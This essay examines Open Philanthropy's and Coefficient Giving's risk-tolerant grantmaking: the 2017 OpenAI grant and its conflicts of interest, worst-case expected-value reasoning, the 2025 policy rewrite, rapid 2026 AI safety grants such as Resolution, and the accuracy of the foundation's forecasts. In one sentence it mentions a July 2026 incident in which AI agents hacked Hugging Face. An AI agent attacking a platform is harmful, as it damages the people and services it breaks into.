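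He predicts that critics will be unfair, but he also accepts "some real risk" that they will be right, however hard the staff try to consider other views. This is a larger concession than accepting a bad reputation. He still thinks that actually being overconfident and underinformed would be extremely harmful to the foundation's work, and elsewhere in the post he distinguishes boldness from arrogance.

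A funder who expects criticism can easily learn to ignore it. If outsiders object to 90% of good long shots and 95% of bad ones, an objection by itself is almost no evidence that a grant is bad. The funder has to consider what the critics say and judge whether they have found a flaw that its own staff missed. This is hard when the critics haven't seen the full case and most of the people who have seen it are friends.

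### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. It first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with a bigger proposal. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million in general support, spread evenly over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work.

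The foundation mainly wanted influence. It thought that money for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It regarded OpenAI and DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, as the leading organizations in industry openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The foundation also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be able to respond to many possible situations rather than bet on one line of research.

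Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage work on alignment, analysis of future policy problems, and basic research. The forecast that OpenAI would matter a great deal was right, but the grant could still have been a mistake.

This grant illustrates all four anti-principles. The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which it thought might be dangerous if some breakthroughs had to stay secure. By the time of the grant, it knew of no clear disagreements but expected that some might arise. It also expected the sum, 60 times its first grant to MIRI, to surprise readers. It said it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on the size, and offered a few notes instead. The grant investigator reviewed the public explanation but did not write it, and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication.

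Open Philanthropy had unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisors to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this publicly. It also said it had relied largely on its technical advisors' views when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organizations, but did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had given an opinion on their own employer.

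The foundation clearly carried out the first of Karnofsky's five measures, disclosure. It also talked to several other organizations, including AI labs and groups concerned with safety, which may have brought in some opposing views. Input from unconnected staff was probably worth less than usual, because the person with the closest ties ran the foundation and was going to take the board seat. The ties don't prove that the grant was a bad idea, since someone with the same beliefs about AI but no friends at OpenAI might also have made it. But in that case, the foundation would have lost little by letting such a person decide.

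Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from serving on grantees' boards, because a board member's duty of loyalty can conflict with a grantmaker's job. It suggests that they attend as observers or offer detailed feedback instead. Open Philanthropy's 2025 summary of the policy had no section on board service.

The conflict of interest grew after the grant. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, and Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat because of the potential conflict. He later disclosed a financial interest in both companies through his wife. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Nobody could have weighed a stake in Anthropic in 2017, because the company did not exist. A yearly list of relationships is more useful than a single disclosure, because a tie that seems harmless when a grant begins can become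 a serious conflict before the grant ends.

### The dispute over the grant's effects

Critics argue that the grant helped increase the danger from AI that Open Philanthropy was trying to reduce. The money may have sped up OpenAI's research and left the world less time to prepare. The partnership may also have made OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs there, including jobs making its systems more capable. Open Philanthropy's influence over OpenAI also did not last. In November 2023 the board, which included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

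Karnofsky had defended the grant that January in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, but he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from the company, because Open Philanthropy had made it in large part to have a say in OpenAI's early decisions. The events of that November weaken this part of his defense, though a board member can do some good in the early years even if the board later loses a fight.

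Another reply came from Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, so he was not a neutral judge. He posted it on an effective altruism forum after rereading some of the messages from around 2016 and discussing the matter with Karnofsky. He gave "effectively 0%" probability to the idea that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. He thought that with less money, OpenAI would most likely have raised funds and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its other early donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed the race down.

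Moskovitz is almost certainly right that OpenAI would have existed anyway, since it was more than a year old when the foundation announced the grant. This doesn't answer the charge that the grant helped it grow. TechStory reports that the money arrived as three gifts of $10 million between 2017 and 2019, when OpenAI was short of cash. Elon Musk, its biggest backer at the time, testified in 2026 that he had given roughly $38 million in total, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, leaving OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash", according to Altman's testimony in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). In 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million, half of its goal, so a $10 million gift would have been about a fifth of the amount raised.

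The money mattered, but it is unclear whether it sped up or slowed down OpenAI's growth. A critic on the forum compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. On those invented figures, a lab with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one success, and another $30 million raises it to 73%. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad because investors also respond to smaller signs of progress. If he is right, with less money OpenAI would have turned to investors earlier and might have grown faster.

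The grant may have had a larger effect through people than through money. One defender of the grant guessed that OpenAI staff with effective altruist motives had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by six months to three years, though the grant was not the reason most of them were there. The same person thought these staff had probably done more good than harm, through their influence and safety work, but a small change in either guess would reverse that conclusion.

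The foundation had planned to ask, at the end of the three years, whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He also said that a board member's influence is hard to prove, and that he was unsure how much he could legally share. Settling the question would require knowing what OpenAI's leaders would have decided without Karnofsky on the board, and how soon they would have found the money elsewhere. Karnofsky and Moskovitz are among the few people with inside knowledge of both, and each has a stake in the answer.

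## The limits that remain, and AI safety grantmaking in 2025 and 2026

If the critics of the OpenAI grant are right, it caused harm, which is worse than failing. A funder that expects most of its projects to fail still needs a way to avoid those that would do serious harm. The anti-principles don't provide one, but Open Philanthropy's 2016 post also lists working principles and discusses how boldness differs from arrogance.

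### The rules Karnofsky kept

Karnofsky offers the working principles tentatively, because hits are rare and he doesn't know enough about the people behind past ones to say what they did right. Staff should begin with the importance, neglectedness and tractability of a problem, which he thinks they can often judge fairly easily. They should also consider how much good a project could plausibly do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could plausibly do if it turned out to be misguided.

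Another of Karnofsky's principles was that a few people with deep knowledge of a field should make the decisions. He hoped that the best-informed staff member for each cause would eventually settle most of its strategy and grants. That person should look for strong leaders and give them money with few or no conditions. Staff should also know the other funders in a field and hesitate to fund anything that would suit one of them, because if that funder was about to pay anyway, the grant only makes the project start a little sooner.

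Some of these rules loosen control over grants. With few decision-makers and few conditions, hardly anyone can stop a bad grant, so a lot depends on how well the decision-makers know the field. Karnofsky's *Projects, People and Processes* (2017) described a "50/40/10" rule that the foundation was trying out. He and Tuna wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of a program officer's grants. For another 40%, they wanted to see how the grants might look very exciting to someone with more context. On the last 10%, they would defer entirely to the program officer, even if they saw no case for a grant, as long as the downside risks were manageable.

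Karnofsky uses "arrogance" to mean holding overconfident views after too little investigation and reflection. He thinks a funder can put a lot of money into a controversial idea with thin evidence without being arrogant, if it is open about its doubts, works hard to understand the case against its own ideas, and avoids implying that other people's causes are unimportant. He also thinks it should treat people with respect, which rules out deception, coercion and other breaches of common-sense ethics.

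The rule against deception and coercion is the firmest limit in the post. Karnofsky makes no exception for high stakes, even though the aim of doing as much good as possible in expectation, taken literally, would permit a lie whenever enough was at stake. He thinks people who were sure of their contrarian ideas have done a great deal of harm by breaking ordinary moral rules to pursue them. He wants people to pursue their own ideas without lying to and interfering with each other so much that cooperation breaks down.

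He also believes that outsiders can tell boldness from arrogance. They can see whether a funder admits its doubts, but it is much harder to see whether its staff tried hard to be well-informed, especially if the funder doesn't expect to justify itself fully in writing.

### Why the worst case matters most in AI safety

The usual argument for tolerating failure assumes that a failed project costs only the money. Karnofsky's imaginary risky grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so it prevents 500 on average. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of causing 10,000 deaths. Its expected value is then

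0.10 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 − 500 = 0

The grant is still twice as likely to be a great success as a disaster, but on average it does no good. A funder who considered only the best case would miss this.

Experience is a poor guide to such risks. A funder that makes 20 independent grants of this kind has a 36% chance of seeing no disasters. If it wrongly believes that the risk of disaster is 1%, it will value each grant at 400 lives, and a clean record will seem to confirm that belief.

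AI safety grants can do serious harm, while in many fields the worst plausible outcome is mild. A drug that fails in a trial, for example, usually leaves the disease no worse. AI safety research is often close to the research that makes AI more capable, so a project can fail to make AI safer and still help companies build more powerful systems. It can also make a dangerous system or company look safe. The foundation funds this work because it thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. If it is right, the harm from accidentally making a catastrophe more likely could be as large as the good from preventing one.

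This also changes what it means when other funders turn a project down. In AI safety, they may have declined because they thought the project was harmful, and a harmful project needs only one funder to go ahead. Ignoring them therefore risks more than wasting money, which is the danger in most fields.

Karnofsky's 2016 rule is fairly weak for a problem this serious. He uses the worst case to decide how cautiously to approach a project and how hard to look for counterarguments, but he doesn't set a level of risk at which the foundation must refuse a project.

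### The 2025 rewrite

Coefficient Giving published its new version of the post in November 2025. Only some of the seven anti-principles have a counterpart in it.

| Rule that the foundation set aside in 2016 | Counterpart in the 2025 rewrite |
|---|---|
| Require strong evidence | Still no need for "conventional validation", but grantees must have a clear strategy and goals |
| Seek a high probability of success | Still open to a high risk of failure, with a warning about optimistic estimates |
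| Defer to experts or conventional wisdom | Still willing to fund ideas that attract skepticism |
| Avoid controversy | No item |
| Justify every grant fully in writing | No item |
| Put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and echo chambers | No item |
| Avoid looking overconfident | No item on appearances, but staff should act "decisively but not overconfidently" and track their forecasts |

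The foundation still doesn't require consensus among its decision-makers, for the reason Karnofsky gave. But it now says it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It also aims for projects whose worst case is "acceptable". The foundation doesn't define that word, but the aim is closer to a real limit than anything Karnofsky wrote about worst cases in 2016.

The most important change is that the foundation now concedes that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that failed bets can have real downsides. Uncertainty can therefore be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated expected value. This considerably weakens the case for long shots, because a funder that picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated, and estimates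 for long shots have the most room for error.

The new demand for a strong track record is harder to reconcile with looking for hits. Coefficient Giving says that past performance predicts future results, and calls this one of its most consistent findings. But in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project, a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. It grew into MATS, which now trains cohorts of about 100 and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, cited it in the March 2026 letter as one of the foundation's most important grantees that didn't look important at first. The rule allows for individuals with "excellent records of execution or insight", so talented students might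 still qualify. But in 2017 Karnofsky warned that a funder who simply backs impressive people will probably end up in fields that are already popular.

The missing items don't show that the foundation has changed its policies. The rewrite also doesn't mention deception or coercion, but that doesn't imply that the foundation now approves of them. The foundation has a separate, detailed policy on conflicts of interest, and it still presents controversial work as a success, including its support for the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which campaigns for more housing and faced well-organized local opposition.

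The foundation admits that some grants have achieved less than it hoped. Its grants for genetic technology against malaria-carrying mosquitoes have not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic funding its grantees lobbied for never came through. The page has no example of a grant that made things worse, the kind of failure that matters most for the worst-case rule.

### Larger and faster grants

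In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported that the foundation had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had written that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating new organizations that could use more money later.

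The foundation has also simplified its approvals. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, whereas in 2016 both Tuna and Karnofsky had to agree. The foundation recently approved a grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. The grant provides an initial $10 million to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The foundation has also started looking for people to found new organizations, through a call for ambitious initiatives described in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*.

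Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026. Resolution wants to use AI to automate much of the theoretical research on alignment and combine it with rigorous experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder. It promised $108 million outright, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) compares the total to Elon Musk's early gifts to OpenAI, which were about a quarter as large.

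The conditions on the $52 million keep the foundation from giving Resolution more than it can use, but neither concerns results, so the foundation could still pay for research that isn't working. This is consistent with Karnofsky's advice to support strong leaders with few conditions. Resolution's founders have relevant experience, having come from the UK AI Security Institute, where Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a small alignment research group.

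### The price of delay and the price of haste

Oehlsen's main argument for speed is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. She is uncertain about this, but points to rapid progress in AI's abilities, AI agents that write software, and the leading companies' revenue growth. She also expects a wave of new philanthropic money. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

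How much a delay matters depends heavily on how much time is left before transformative AI arrives. If a project does good in proportion to that time, delaying it three months for an investigation reduces its value by about 8% when transformative AI is three years away, and by about 1% when it is 20 years away.

Whether the investigation is worth the 8% loss from delay depends on how much harm the grant could do. The grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 5% chance of causing 10,000 has an expected value of zero. A three-month investigation that would catch half of the disasters in advance would raise that to 250 lives, or 230 after the loss from delay. If the grant had no chance of causing a disaster, the investigation would only reduce the expected value, by 40 lives. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to approve long shots quickly only when the grants couldn't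 backfire.

The foundation has partly adopted this distinction. In his March letter, Berger favored shorter investigations and approvals for "lower-risk grants". Oehlsen wrote that the foundation had removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants "clearly above our bar". The bar is the minimum expected return that justifies a grant, so a grant can be far above it and still have a terrible worst case. The length of the investigation should depend on how bad that worst case is.

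Resolution's worst case seems fairly mild on this test. Resolution says it won't do any large training runs, so it is unlikely to build a more powerful AI model itself. Its research could still give companies false confidence in an unsafe system, and six weeks is a short time to consider that possibility.

Having one approver suits Karnofsky's wish for few decision-makers, as long as the grant investigator knows the field well. But the foundation is short of investigators. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It also said that some of its generalist grantmakers had joined straight from university. At 2,000 working hours a year, $30 million comes to $15,000 an hour. In 2016 one staff member alone spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research before a $500,000 grant,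 or an hour for every $5,000. Large grants take less time per dollar, and the foundation knows much more about AI safety than it did then. Still, a grantmaker working at the new rate has much less time to discover that a promising project is a bad idea.

Staff time also limits how much the foundation can give. In a reply to the May post, one reader named five organizations that could each put another $10 million to good use and asked why the foundation didn't fund them. The answer was that some groups were waiting for staff to investigate them, and that others could do some good with the money but not enough to meet the foundation's standard. So the foundation still turns down grants that it thinks would do some good. This limits waste but does much less to prevent harm, because a project that looks excellent on an optimistic estimate will easily meet the standard.

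Rapid growth also makes grantees more dependent on the foundation. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that major AI safety funders, including Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so a crash could cut many grantees' funding at once. That is a reason to spend some of the money sooner, and for an organization like Resolution to find other donors, as it plans to do.

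### Timaeus and the meaning of a hit

Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the foundation's early bets on AI safety "have aged really well". Smith mentions Redwood Research, a safety group that the foundation helped start. OpenAI brought it in to help analyze a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. This is good evidence that Redwood has become useful, though nobody can say how much safer AI is as a result.

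Manifund, a nonprofit that gives budgets to individual experts so that they can make grants, has tried to put a number on one of its own successes. In August 2023 its experts gave $143,000 to Timaeus, which began as a planned six-month research project. Timaeus merged into Resolution in June 2026. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the grant like an investment in a start-up:

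1. Timaeus deserves credit for perhaps 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
2. It raised about $600,000 from all its donors in 2023, so the "return" on that money was about 53 times.
3. The original $143,000 would therefore now be worth $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million that the program had given out in total.

Manifund's last step deserves some credit because it accounts for the failures, which people who argue for hits-based giving often leave out. It compares one success with the cost of the whole program, so the program would still be worth more than it cost even if every other grant had achieved nothing.

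But the $32 million is a cost. Early investors in a start-up own something they can sell when its value rises, whereas a donor who gives a charity a bigger grant has spent more money and bought nothing of value unless the work succeeds. If Resolution's research fails, the $160 million grant will have made the failure much more expensive, yet it would still count as a 53-fold return under Manifund's method.

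A later grant is some evidence of quality, because a well-informed funder has looked at the organization and liked it. But that evidence is only as good as the funder's judgment, which is what a test of hits-based giving should examine. If early donors count later grants as proof of success, and later donors count early success as a track record, an organization can keep looking better without anyone checking its research.

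The 20% share is also a guess. At 10% the return would be about 27 times, and at 50%, roughly the share of the founding team that came from Timaeus, it would be 133 times. None of these figures accounts for what would have happened without Manifund. Another fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, credits Manifund's experts with being first rather than with giving the most, and the founder of Timaeus said their money let work start months earlier. If so, Manifund deserves credit for those months but not for everything Timaeus did afterward.

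There is better evidence for some of the other grants that Manifund counts as hits. A $190,000 grant helped pay for a set of 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge, which became the standard test for researchers trying to make AI models forget such knowledge. A $2,500 grant was the first funding for Neuronpedia, whose tools for studying the inner workings of AI models are now used at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In both cases, other people chose to use what was funded. This doesn't show that the grants helped prevent a catastrophe, but unlike a later grant, it is a result of the work.

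### How accurate the foundation's forecasts are

Tracked forecasts could provide a better test of judgment, because staff commit to them before they know what will happen. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the foundation began experimenting with numerical forecasts in early 2016. The fullest public record is Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. They had scored 743 as true or false.

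Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The foundation scored 0.217, only slightly better than always saying 50%. Untrained volunteers in a forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, though on different questions.

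The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they called 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. They were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspected this was because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. They also seemed overconfident when they were nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight such forecasts. Events they gave less than a 10% chance happened 12% of the time, about twice as often as they expected.

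That last figure is mildly encouraging for a funder of long shots, but these forecasts were mostly about hiring, deadlines and other milestones. Only 13% looked four or more years ahead, while a hit may take decades. The staff member who made a forecast usually scored it as well, and 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. One of Prieto's examples is an 80% chance that the foundation will want to renew a grant. This has the same flaw as Manifund's calculation, because a funder can make the forecast come true by continuing to like the grantee.

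The record also predates the billion-dollar budget and the 12-day approval. To test the new process, the foundation could publish the predictions its staff made about Resolution's research before approving the grant, and have an outsider score them.
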